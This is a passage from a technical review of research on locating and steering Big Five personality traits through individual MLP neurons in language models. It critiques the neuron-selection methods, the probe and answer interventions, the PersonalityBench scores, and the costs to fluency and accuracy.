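The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one, though some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

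Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but its output has one simple effect, which is to make the word "John" more likely.

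This study is the most relevant of these to personality neurons because its model is a later version of the one that Harada and Hamada, Deng and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all use, with the same number of layers and neurons. It also suggests a gap in the personality studies, which select neurons by activation alone and don't examine what each one adds to the stream. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used both kinds of evidence to choose neurons for safety work. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

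Linsefors (2026) also gives a theoretical argument for neurons in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects models to compress concepts in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, but not in the neurons themselves, where overlapping concepts would interfere too much. If this is right, the old worry about overlapping concepts applies to the residual stream but not to the MLP's hidden layer.

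The matter isn't settled. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Tigges and colleagues' test of weak activations to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The share of neurons needed for each token falls as models get larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to describe on its own, the set needed for a single token is far too large for a person to follow.

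### One main job

If most neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct do have one main function, that would remove a general objection to personality neurons, which is that a single neuron can't mean anything. It would also make labels more useful, because a label that correctly describes a neuron in one set of texts should mostly fit it in another.

A neuron with only one function doesn't necessarily serve a personality trait. It might respond to the word "others", add exclamation marks, or make the word "Extraversion" more likely after a list of labels. Any of these neurons could pass the selection tests.

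Clean neurons might even make an Extraversion neuron less likely. The trait is a broad summary of sociability, assertiveness and energy, and a model may have separate neurons for parties, leadership, loud voices and physical activity. Cammarata found something like this in image models, where a small network has one neuron for cars in general and a larger one has many neurons for particular kinds of car. Shone and Dunlap similarly found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. In the same way, each neuron in a set of extraversion neurons could represent something narrower than the trait, and "extraversion" would be the researchers' name for the whole set.

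A striking effect on how a model describes itself doesn't establish a neuron's function either. The *Neuron Persona Library* tested each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B separately, pushing it up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, it replied "I am a smallpox virus." That neuron may simply relate to disease. The pushes were also very strong, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream vector, and the experiment used only one question.

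If a neuron has a main job, it may also shift with the model's character and still have nothing to do with personality. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at extreme values, above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. None of the personality studies requires such extreme values when selecting neurons, so many of the neurons that shift in layer 12 may be moving within a range where they have little effect on the model.

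Researchers could check this by recording the selected neurons' activations on a large sample of ordinary text. If a neuron's activation reaches only its 60th percentile on "Is outgoing, sociable" but its 99th on recipes, it is better described as a recipe neuron, even if its AP for Extraversion is a perfect 1.

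## Can the neurons change how a model classifies trait descriptions?

A neuron that is highly active on Extraversion items may have no influence on what the model does. To test for such influence, Harada and Hamada ran two intervention experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one measuring a probe's prediction and the other the trait name the model gives as its answer. Both used the same classification task as the selection stage.

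### How the interventions work

Suppose Harada and Hamada want the model to classify "Tends to be lazy", a Conscientiousness item, as Extraversion. They can boost the Extraversion neurons, suppress the Conscientiousness neurons, or do both. To boost a neuron, they set it to the 99th percentile of its values on the 12 items for the target trait. To suppress one, they set it to the 1st percentile of its values on items about other traits. (Their methods section instead describes percentiles over all 60 items.) With only 12 values, the 99th percentile is almost the maximum, so a boosted neuron gets roughly the value it has on the Extraversion item that activates it most.

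For the probe, they change the top 30% of neurons in layer 16, where the probe is most accurate. For the model's own answer, they change the top 30% across the whole model, but only while it produces the first token of the answer. They then compare the probabilities of the trait names and count the most probable one as the answer, as the same two researchers, 原田 and 濱田, explain in an earlier Japanese version of the study, *大規模言語モデルにおける性格概念の表現位置と操作可能性* (2026). That version describes the same pattern of results with the top 10% of neurons, so using 30% doesn't seem to have changed the overall pattern.

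In the probe experiment, Harada and Hamada test only statements that the probe classified correctly before the intervention. Otherwise, an intervention that happened to correct a mistake would count as a success. They report the targeted success rate (TSR), which is the share of trials in which the label changes to the intended one, and spillover, which is the share in which it changes to an unintended one.

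For example, suppose the goal is to move ten Conscientiousness items to Extraversion. Six change to Extraversion, one changes to Agreeableness, and three stay where they were. The TSR is 0.6 and the spillover is 0.1. Completely random answers would give a TSR of 0.2 and a spillover of 0.6, since there are five labels. Each target has at most 48 items from other traits to move, so one item changes the TSR by at least two percentage points.

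### Results on the probe

Boosting alone moved predictions to the target trait with little or no spillover. Suppression alone mostly scattered them across the other traits, with a TSR only about a quarter of the spillover. This is close to what we'd expect if suppression only pushed items away from their original label. Items would then land on the intended one of the other four labels a quarter of the time, making the TSR a third of the spillover.

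Combining suppression and boosting worked best, with a TSR above 0.8 for some traits and little spillover. Harada and Hamada suggest that the two effects roughly add up, because suppression removes evidence for the original trait while boosting adds evidence for the new one.

A linear probe would produce this pattern whether or not the model uses the neurons. Suppose the probe reads the residual stream just after the MLP block in layer 16. Its score for trait $c$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, with weights $w_c$. If an intervention changes the full values of a set of neurons $S$ from $v_j$ to $v_j'$, the score changes by

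$$\Delta s_c = \sum_{j\in S}(v_j'-v_j)\,(w_c\cdot m_j)$$

where $m_j$ is row $j$ of $W_2$, the vector that neuron $j$ adds to the stream. Every neuron contributes separately, so boosting one set and suppressing another must have additive effects on the scores, provided the sets don't overlap.

### Why the probe is easy to move

Setting every neuron in layer 16 to its average full value on the Extraversion items would make the block add its average Extraversion output to the stream, whatever the statement was. The probe learned to recognise Extraversion from streams that contained this output, so its prediction should move towards Extraversion almost by construction. Harada and Hamada change only 30% of the layer's neurons for each trait, but they set those neurons to extreme values instead of average ones.

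To estimate how extreme these values are, suppose a weakly selective neuron's values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, both on Extraversion items and on the others. If its AUROC is 0.55, enough to reach the top 30% on pure noise, its two averages are only 0.18 apart. Boosting it to the 99th percentile of 12 values raises it about 1.75 above its average on the other items, or ten times the difference between the averages. A real statement is unlikely to put thousands of neurons near their maximum at once, so the probe is responding to a state that the model probably never reaches by reading text.

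The result isn't completely trivial, because the stream also contains everything the earlier layers added, and the changes in layer 16 were large enough to outweigh it. Harada and Hamada also fix only the pre-activation, so the factor from $W_3$ could have weakened or reversed a neuron's contribution. The experiment shows that these neurons can strongly affect the output of a linear formula applied to the stream. But it could succeed even if no later layer used the changed information.

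### Results on the model's own answer

The trait name that the model produces is better evidence, because the change has to pass through the model's remaining layers. The highest TSR on this measure was roughly 0.5, for Extraversion, with relatively little spillover. Harada and Hamada could also move answers to Agreeableness and Negative Emotionality, but spillover was about as large as the TSR, and many answers changed to Extraversion instead. The effects were smaller overall for Conscientiousness and Open-Mindedness.

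Harada and Hamada link the drift toward Extraversion to the overlap between its neurons and those of other traits. But the drift could also be a side effect of disrupting the model. If a model with 30% of its neurons overwritten tends to answer "Extraversion" by default, that answer would count as a success when Extraversion is the target and as spillover when the target is any other trait. Such a default would explain both Extraversion's good result and the drift. It wouldn't easily explain why the effects were smaller for Conscientiousness and Open-Mindedness, since a general breakdown should affect every target. Changing the order of the trait names in the prompt would help show whether the model has a default answer.

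Changing the neurons in layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the answer, although the same layer gave the strong probe results. Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the model counteract or dilute the change. Attention could be one cause if they changed the neurons only at the final token, where they recorded them. The vectors for the words "Tends to be lazy" would then remain intact, and attention in later layers could copy information about laziness back to the final token. A probe at layer 16 would not detect this because it reads the stream before those layers run.

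### Encoded and used information

A model encodes a piece of information if someone can recover it from the model's activations. It uses the information if changing that information in the activations would change the output. For example, a buyer can read how far a car has travelled from its odometer, but the engine doesn't depend on the reading. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that a list of neurons can be good for recovering information but not the best for changing the model's output.

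"On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models" studied grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT. It used "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of each word's vector, not units in an MLP's hidden layer. It ranked these coordinates in three ways. The Linear and Gaussian rankings came from trained probes. The Probeless ranking ordered coordinates by how much their average values differed between labels, from largest to smallest.

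Antverg and Belinkov trained classifiers on the top neurons alone to test what those neurons encode. They tested what the model uses by shifting the neurons from their average for one label towards their average for another and letting the rest of the model predict the word. For tense, a successful shift would turn "makes" into "made". If the word became "prepared" instead, the shift had changed more than the tense.

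The best ranking differed between the two tests. For classification, Gaussian was the best with small sets of neurons, and Probeless was usually the worst of the three. But Probeless was usually the most effective when the researchers changed the neurons. For Spanish number in the last layer, shifting 80 Probeless neurons produced the right word with the wrong number in 40% of predictions. Gaussian reached only 16%, even with 140 neurons. In a second model, XLM-R, Linear did about as well as Probeless, but Gaussian still did worse.

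This matters for Harada and Hamada's selection because average precision measures only how well a neuron's activation ranks the statements. It ignores the size of the differences in activation, which Probeless uses to rank neurons. A neuron whose activation is 0.01 higher on every Extraversion item than on any other item gets the same perfect average precision as one whose activation is 10 higher, though the smaller difference may not affect the model.

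The effect also depends on how the neurons are changed. For Spanish gender in layer 2, Antverg and Belinkov set the top 50 Probeless neurons to zero, and the model got only 1% of words wrong. When they shifted the same 50 neurons towards the other gender, it got 49% wrong, with 37% wrong in the intended way. So a weak effect from one kind of intervention doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the neurons. Harada and Hamada's boosting is closer to the shift, because it gives the neurons values associated with a new label.

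Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found an even sharper contrast in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but adding a vector for the target answer in the early layers didn't make that answer any more likely. Billa could predict where adding a vector would work by taking the model's final step, which turns a vector into scores for the next token, and applying it to the vectors in earlier layers. Adding a vector worked best in layers where this already gave the right answer. At layer 22, it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but the same kind of change at layer 13 had no effect.

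Layer 16 is the middle of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so Harada and Hamada may have chosen a layer where the trait is easy to read but not yet in a form that affects the answer. In Billa's tests on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, the right answers to factual questions also became readable in this way only in roughly the last quarter of the layers. An obvious next experiment would be to change the neurons in a single later layer, such as layer 25. If that worked, the choice of layer would mostly explain the failure at layer 16, and we'd have less reason to think that the rest of the model was counteracting the change. Intervening in the middle can still work, since Billa found that a direction for refusing requests worked well at the middle layer of a small Llama model.

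Selecting neurons by their activation may also pick the wrong ones for changing an answer. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the SAE features that best detect something in the input are rarely the ones that make the model write about it. When they amplified a layer 8 feature that responded to the word "primary", the model either carried on as before or began repeating "school". Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Researchers could filter neurons in a similar way, for example by checking whether amplifying each one makes the word "Extraversion" more likely.

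### Random neurons and new statements

Without a reported comparison with the same number of random neurons, we can't tell how much the selection contributed. Setting a random 30% of layer 16's neurons to their 99th percentile values on the Extraversion items might also move the probe towards Extraversion, because each neuron would take a value from an Extraversion statement and together they would reproduce part of the layer's usual output for that trait. The selected neurons would have to move the probe clearly further than random ones to show that the ranking had found something special.

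A second control would keep the selected neurons but use the wrong values. For example, researchers could set the Extraversion neurons to the 99th percentile of their activations on the Conscientiousness items. If the answer still changed to "Extraversion", which neurons are set would matter more than the values they are set to.

Random controls sometimes change the conclusion. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) edited a few components in four Gemma 4 models that tended to get stuck repeating themselves. On new prompts and random seeds, the edits reduced the number of loops from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. The researchers also made five random edits per model, matched to the chosen ones in layer, size and type. The chosen edits clearly beat the random ones in some cases, but the comparison showed no clear difference for one model,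 or for another when it reasoned before answering. Without the random edits, all of the improvement would have looked like evidence for the chosen components.

Harada and Hamada also seem to use the same 60 items to select neurons, set their values, choose which layer to change in the probe experiment, and measure success. When they move "Tends to be lazy" to Extraversion, they have already used that statement to help choose the Extraversion neurons. They could avoid this by repeating the whole selection without the item they are about to test.

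Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used a stricter design with BERT. They used 40% of the sentences to train the probes that guided their interventions, another 40% to train separate probes for checking the results, and the remaining 20% for testing. They also checked whether an intervention changed its target property, which was whether a subject was singular or plural, and left another property unchanged. Interventions that replaced one value with another did better than those that tried to remove the information. This fits Harada and Hamada's finding that boosting shifts the probe's predictions to a chosen trait, while suppression mainly scatters them.

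Spillover is a narrow check on side effects because it counts only wrong trait labels. An intervention could have no spillover and still destroy the information about whether a statement describes a quiet or an outgoing person. A separate probe for reverse-keyed items could detect that loss.

### A gap between representation and behaviour

Harada and Hamada conclude that there is a gap between representational control and behavioural control. They can readily change what a probe reads inside the model, but they have much less control over what the model produces. The gap is real in the sense that the answers were harder to move, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

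| | Probe's prediction | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons changed for each trait | About 4,300, all in layer 16 | About 137,600, across the model |
| What determines the label | A linear classifier trained on the BFI-2 items | The probabilities of the trait names |
| Highest TSR | Above 0.8 | Roughly 0.5 |
| Effect of changing layer 16 alone | Strong | Almost none |

The last row gives the clearest comparison, because the changes are in the same layer. It supports the distinction between information a model encodes and information it uses, though only for the middle of one model. In the rest of the table, the neurons look even less like precise controls. For each trait, the intervention on the answer changes nearly a hundred times as many neurons as a typical intervention by Zheng and colleagues, yet it fails about half the time even on the trait where it works best.

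Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found a similar gap using directions in the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then found directions that tracked the characters' scores. These directions were good at separating adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait. Adding the Extraversion direction also changed which five of ten statements the model chose to describe itself. But adding it had no visible effect when the prompt included a description of an extraverted character, and it made little difference to open-ended answers. The prompt text may also outweigh changes to the neurons in Harada and Hamada's experiment, where the statement itself indicates which trait is correct.

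"Behaviour" is also too broad a word for what Harada and Hamada measure. The model answers with a single trait name, and they compare only the first token. If the prompt uses the full names, the answer "Negative Emotionality" may depend on the word "Negative" alone, which the model could favour for reasons unrelated to anxiety or sadness. More importantly, a model that answers "Extraversion" after reading "Tends to be lazy" has misclassified a sentence without becoming more talkative or sociable. Since the selection treats outgoing and quiet people as equally good examples of Extraversion, there is little reason to expect that boosting these neurons would make the model act outgoing rather than quiet.

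## Can they change the personality shown in free text, and at what cost?

NPTI and DPN-LE, which select neurons by contrasting opposite characters, aim to change the personality a model shows when it answers open questions. Both keep the neuron changes in place while the model writes its whole answer, and the answers do change. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the model gives advice on a conflict at work. When pushed towards low Agreeableness, it begins "Ugh, really?" and dismisses the matter as "drama". It proposes mediation and writes that everyone should feel "valued and heard" when pushed towards high Agreeableness.

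### The PersonalityBench score

To measure such changes, Deng and colleagues set aside about 90 questions per trait, separate from the 36,000 they used to find neurons. The model answers each question twice, once pushed towards the high end of the trait and once towards the low end. ChatGPT then rates each answer from 1 to 5 on how strongly it shows the trait and, separately, on how fluent it is.

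Wei and colleagues spell out how the two trait ratings combine. A low-pole rating counts as 6 minus the rating, so a thoroughly introverted answer, which gets 1 for Extraversion, earns 5 points. If $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the average ratings for the two poles, the score is

$$r_{\text{high}} + (6 - r_{\text{low}}) = 6 + (r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})$$

The maximum is 10, but an intervention that does nothing scores 6, because the two ratings are then equal and cancel out. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 5.99. A score of 9.43 therefore means the ratings for the two poles differ by 3.43 points out of a possible 4.

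The total doesn't show which pole produced the difference. Chat models are usually agreeable to begin with. In *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded an unmodified model's answers 91 out of 100 for compassion. For a model like that, a high Agreeableness score mostly shows that the method can make it unpleasant.

### Neurons against prompts

Deng and colleagues compared NPTI with two prompts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One uses a single adjective, as in "you are an extraverted person", and the other uses a detailed description of the trait, written by ChatGPT. They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to take on each personality. The table also includes Zheng and colleagues' scores for DPN-LE.

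| Trait | NPTI | DPN-LE | One-adjective prompt | Detailed prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.64 | 9.47 | 9.72 | 9.68 | 9.87 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.25 | 8.75 | 9.24 | 9.24 | 9.23 |
| Extraversion | 9.86 | 8.82 | 9.50 | 9.46 | 9.86 |
| Neuroticism | 9.92 | 9.93 | 7.18 | 9.54 | 9.42 |
| Openness | 8.50 | 8.58 | 6.31 | 9.21 | 9.66 |
| Average | 9.43 | 9.11 | 8.39 | 9.43 | 9.61 |

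NPTI ties with the detailed prompt and beats the one-adjective prompt by about a point. Nearly all of that lead comes from Neuroticism and Openness. For Openness, the one-adjective prompt scores 6.31, which is close to no effect. It uses the adjectives "open" and "closed", and in everyday English "closed" more often describes a secretive person than a conventional one. The lead may therefore be due as much to a poorly chosen word as to the neurons.

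NPTI also relies on a prompt that tells the model to imagine being a real person and to answer with its "authentic thoughts and emotions", without naming a trait. The neurons then determine what kind of person the model plays.

Small differences in the table mean little. Zheng and colleagues reran both prompts on the same model and got 8.69 for the single adjective and 9.35 for the detailed description. With the single adjective, the Openness score rose from 6.31 to 7.42. They took NPTI's score of 9.43 from Deng and colleagues' paper. NPTI's lead of 0.32 over DPN-LE is about as large as the difference between two runs of the same prompt.

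NPTI's answers were more consistent. The variance of its ratings, summed over the two poles, averaged 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the detailed prompt. Its fluency score, the sum of both ratings with a maximum of 10, was 9.86, slightly below the prompts' 9.94 and 9.92.

Human judges also ranked NPTI and the detailed prompt close together, and which one ranked higher differed between two studies. Deng and colleagues had five people rank five methods' answers to 200 questions by how well they expressed the intended trait. NPTI had the best average rank, 2.27, followed by the detailed prompt at 2.32, fine-tuning at 2.37 and the single adjective at 2.79. The judges preferred NPTI for Neuroticism and Extraversion, and the detailed prompt for Openness and Conscientiousness. Wei and colleagues had five psychology graduate students rank four methods, and the detailed prompt ranked better than NPTI,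 at 2.42 against 2.62.

### Results on other models

NPTI compares better with prompting on other models. Deng and colleagues tested the first three models below, and Wei and colleagues tested the other four. The scores are averages over the five traits.

| Model | NPTI | One-adjective prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 8.22 | 7.98 | 7.41 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 9.15 | 7.91 | 8.86 |
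| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.47 | 8.55 | 8.27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.28 | 6.87 | 7.90 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.83 | 8.63 | 9.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.81 | 8.81 | 9.27 |
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 9.55 | 9.20 | 9.37 |

NPTI has the best average on all seven models. Its lead over the better prompt is largest on the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which probably follows a written description less reliably. The comparison somewhat favors NPTI, because the researchers adjusted its strength to suit different models but don't report adjusting the prompts. The detailed prompt did worse than a single adjective on two of the models, which suggests a better description was possible.

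DPN-LE averaged 8.89 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zheng and colleagues call this the best average, but they compared it only with prompts. NPTI averaged 9.47 on the same model.

NPTI looks much weaker in a test by other researchers. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) used it as a baseline in *Personality Vector*, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They turned the items of an older Big Five questionnaire into interview questions and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Agreeableness ranged only from 3.0 to 4.2, even when they varied NPTI's strength from 0.1 to 2.0 in both directions. In Deng and colleagues' test, the gap between the two poles of Agreeableness was 3.64 points. With Sun and colleagues' own method, which adds the weight changes from a fine-tuned model to the original model, scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9.

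Sun and colleagues also set all five traits at once and measured how well the ratings correlated with the intended levels. The correlation averaged 0.43 for NPTI and 0.83 for prompts made of adjectives. For Neuroticism, NPTI's correlation was −0.07, so it no longer controlled that trait. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the averages were 0.33 for NPTI and 0.88 for the prompts.

The questions may explain much of the difference. PersonalityBench uses dilemmas that ChatGPT wrote to draw out the trait, while an interview question such as "Are you sometimes shy or inhibited?" is easier to answer neutrally. NPTI's near-perfect scores may therefore depend on the use of such dilemmas.

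### Fewer neurons or a weaker push?

DPN-LE changes about 1,400 neurons per trait, and Zheng and colleagues tested whether that is the right number. They selected different shares of the neurons in layers 12 to 31 and kept the strength at 1.0:

| Share of neurons changed | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1% | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 2% | 8.63 | 8.13 |
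| 3% | 8.68 | 7.78 |

Increasing the share of neurons changed from 0.1% to 0.5% adds about a point to the trait score. Increasing it further to 3% adds almost nothing and makes the text worse. Zheng and colleagues conclude that changing a few neurons closely tied to the trait works better than changing many loosely tied ones.

The test doesn't quite support this, because adding neurons also makes the total push stronger. Raising the strength alone has a similar effect. With the share of neurons fixed at 0.5%, raising the strength from 1.0 to 1.5 leaves the average trait score almost unchanged, at 8.49, but cuts fluency from 9.33 to 5.42. For Extraversion, fluency falls to 2.67, near the minimum of 2, and the trait score falls to 6.20, so the answers no longer show much of a personality. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to reduce the strength as they add neurons, keeping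 the total push the same.

DPN-LE's main reported score of 9.11 is higher than any average in these tests. It appears to come from choosing the best strength, between 0.8 and 1.5, separately for each trait and pole. Zheng and colleagues measured the method's side effects at a strength of 0.8, so their results may not reflect the side effects of the settings that produced the 9.11 score.

### The cost in general ability

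In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 75.36% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. With NPTI at a strength of 1.4, the value Deng and colleagues chose for their trait scores, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the high poles and 41 for the low poles. Accuracy was lowest for low Openness, at about 9%.

Deng and colleagues had reported only slight declines for the same method, model and set of problems. Wei and colleagues' IRIS, a version of NPTI that selects neurons by topic, also had a fairly small effect. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

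| Intervention | High poles, average | Low poles, average | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI, strength 1.4 (Zheng's test) | −16.0 | −40.8 | −66.0, low Openness |
| NPTI, strength not stated (Deng's test) | −1.0 | −2.6 | −4.1, low Openness |
| IRIS | −3.1 | −3.9 | −9.5, low Openness |
| Weighted DPN-LE, strength 0.8 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −17.9, low Extraversion |

The losses in the two NPTI results differ about fifteenfold, but the ten poles rank in a similar order (rank correlation about 0.89). In both, low Openness does the most harm, followed by low Extraversion and low Agreeableness, and high Conscientiousness does the least. We would expect this if Deng and colleagues had used a weaker push for their mathematics test.

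The test set-up could also explain the gap. Deng et al. and Wei et al. both followed the configuration in Meta's Llama documentation, while Zheng et al. don't describe theirs. If only one of the prompts included worked solutions, they might have kept the model on task. Running NPTI at several strengths with one fixed prompt would show whether the set-up explains the gap.

Lower accuracy also may not mean that the model has lost the ability to do arithmetic. Wei and colleagues found that pushing a model towards low Openness can make it refuse to engage, which suits the character but scores zero on a test. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that high Neuroticism produced anxious answers that lacked confidence, and cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 76.5% to 69.5%. Counting refusals and unfinished answers separately from wrong calculations would show how much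 of the loss comes from the character rather than from lost ability.

DPN-LE's smaller losses are weaker evidence in its favor than they seem, because it also changed the personality less. At a strength of 0.8, the weighted version has a trait score of only 7.84, well below the one-adjective prompt. For every point of trait score above 6, it loses about 3.5 points of accuracy on GSM8K, while NPTI loses about 8 in Zheng and colleagues' test. DPN-LE still does better by this measure, but the comparison assumes that damage grows in proportion to the trait score, and the sharp fall in fluency at high strengths suggests that it doesn't. A fair comparison would use equal trait scores, but nobody has reported one.

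Changing fewer neurons doesn't always do less harm. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, NPTI lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 5.1 points for the high poles and 6.5 for the low ones. The unweighted version of DPN-LE changes fewer neurons than NPTI, but it lowered the share by 6.2 and 8.2 points.

Personality prompts can also reduce accuracy. *More Than Just Style* (2026) found that they did so on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in every condition it tested. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, two prompts lowered accuracy by 3.7 and 5.7 points on ARC-Easy, but by less than 2 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. In models trained to have a personality, accuracy mostly changed by less than 1.2 points. Neuron methods should therefore have to beat a prompted model on these tests. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report how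 their prompts affect mathematics.

Findings that steering does no harm also need checking. Feng and colleagues report that PERSONA, which adds vectors to the residual stream, barely affects scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But their system sets the steering strength for each question, and on MMLU it applied almost no steering. The result shows that the system can turn steering off when it isn't needed, but provides little evidence of how the vectors affect the model's knowledge.

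### What a model grader can miss

OpenAI's models wrote the character descriptions and questions in PersonalityBench, and they also grade the answers. If these models share a stereotype of an extravert, NPTI could score well by reproducing it.

Sun and colleagues had ten people rate 400 interview answers that GPT-4o had already rated, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.92. A model grader can evidently recognise a character about as well as people do. But people also recognise stereotypes, so agreement between the two doesn't show that an answer expresses more than a familiar tone of voice.

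Some of NPTI's answers suggest that much of the change is in tone. In one example from Wei and colleagues, a model pushed towards high Agreeableness sees a friend walking home alone the night before a deadline. It offers to help, but it also exclaims "that's so sweet of me!" and drops its final g's throughout, writing "walkin'", "gettin'" and "prioritizin'". A folksy accent is not part of the definition of Agreeableness. In another example, a model pushed towards low Openness is asked to write a fairy tale. It complains about the task but then writes a highly imaginative story, so only its tone suggests low Openness.

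Sun and colleagues also measured personality without relying on a model's judgment. They had each model introduce itself in 300 words and counted words from categories that earlier research links to each trait, such as words about friends and politeness for Agreeableness. With all five traits set at once, the word counts had an average correlation with the intended levels of 0.21 for NPTI and 0.29 for prompts made of adjectives. The effect is much less obvious in these counts than in GPT-4o's ratings, though low correlations are not surprising because word counts are a crude measure of personality.

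A more basic limit is that the PersonalityBench grader rates only the trait the researchers meant to change. If pushing the Extraversion neurons also makes the model kinder and less anxious, the Extraversion score doesn't reflect those side effects. Harada and Hamada at least counted how often an intervention moved a label to the wrong trait. PersonalityBench could easily add a similar check by having the grader rate every answer for all five traits.

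Badly written text can also get a high trait score. Of the strengths tested, 1.2 gives DPN-LE its highest Openness score, 8.97, but fluency falls to 5.56. Researchers therefore need to read the trait and fluency scores together. Wei and colleagues point out that several methods are already close to the maximum on both.

### No test of a single neuron

None of these personality studies measures how changing a single neuron affects a trait. Deng and colleagues describe one Agreeableness neuron, number 12,975, in detail, but they only recorded its activity. The smallest group they changed was the selected neurons in one layer. When they tested layers separately for Agreeableness and Neuroticism, the middle layers had the greatest effect, even though most of the selected neurons are in deeper layers. The number of neurons a method finds in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much changing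 them affects the trait.

Zheng and colleagues' smallest set, 0.1% of the neurons in 20 layers, still has up to 287 neurons. Together they raise the trait score by 1.55 above the baseline of 6, or about 0.005 per neuron on average. A few neurons might produce most of the increase, while others have no effect or lower the score. A rating from 1 to 5 is too coarse to detect such small effects. A more sensitive test would change one neuron at a time and measure how much this raises the probability of a prewritten extraverted answer relative to an introverted one.

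The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed neurons one at a time, but it asked the model who it was and didn't measure any Big Five trait. A similar search with PersonalityBench questions would take a lot of compute for a whole model, but not for the roughly 1,400 neurons in a DPN-LE set.

Selecting neurons may not be necessary for a high score. Feng and colleagues add vectors to the residual stream at a single layer without choosing any neurons, and their method averages 9.60 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against NPTI's 9.43. The lead comes entirely from Openness, and NPTI is slightly better on average for the other four traits. Because both methods change the personality in the model's answers about equally well, being able to make that change doesn't show that the trait belongs to particular neurons.

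## Do the effects hold across situations, questionnaires and social tasks?

Traits recur across situations, so neurons that carry a trait should shift the model's behavior in the same direction whether it is discussing money or music, and whether it is rating questionnaire items or giving advice. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction, mostly with methods that steer whole answers.

### Separate neurons for 30 topics

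In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that stable traits alone can't explain how people behave in different situations. He and Yuichi Shoda later looked for consistency in the link between situation and behaviour. On this view, someone who is always talkative with friends and always silent in meetings is consistent. Wei and colleagues based IRIS, their topic-based version of NPTI, on this idea.

Researchers sorted the PersonalityBench questions into 30 topics, such as "money and finance" and "history and nostalgia", and applied NPTI's selection rule to each topic separately, which gave 30 sets of neurons for each trait. To compare the sets, they turned each into a vector with one entry per neuron in the model. The entry is the neuron's firing rate if it belongs to the set, and zero otherwise. When they plotted these vectors using PCA, topics with similar content lay close together, but the most distant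 topics within one trait were about as far apart as two different traits.

The way the vectors are built probably exaggerates these distances. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of the extraverted character's tokens on both money and music questions. On money questions, its rate is 10.1 percentage points higher for the extravert than for the introvert, so it passes the 10-point threshold and its entry is 0.60. On music questions, the gap is 9.9 points, so its entry is 0. The entries differ by 0.60 even though the neuron behaves almost identically in both topics. Comparing the gaps directly would avoid this. The reported distance is also for the most distant of 435 pairs of topics, and the largest of so many distances will be high even if most are small.

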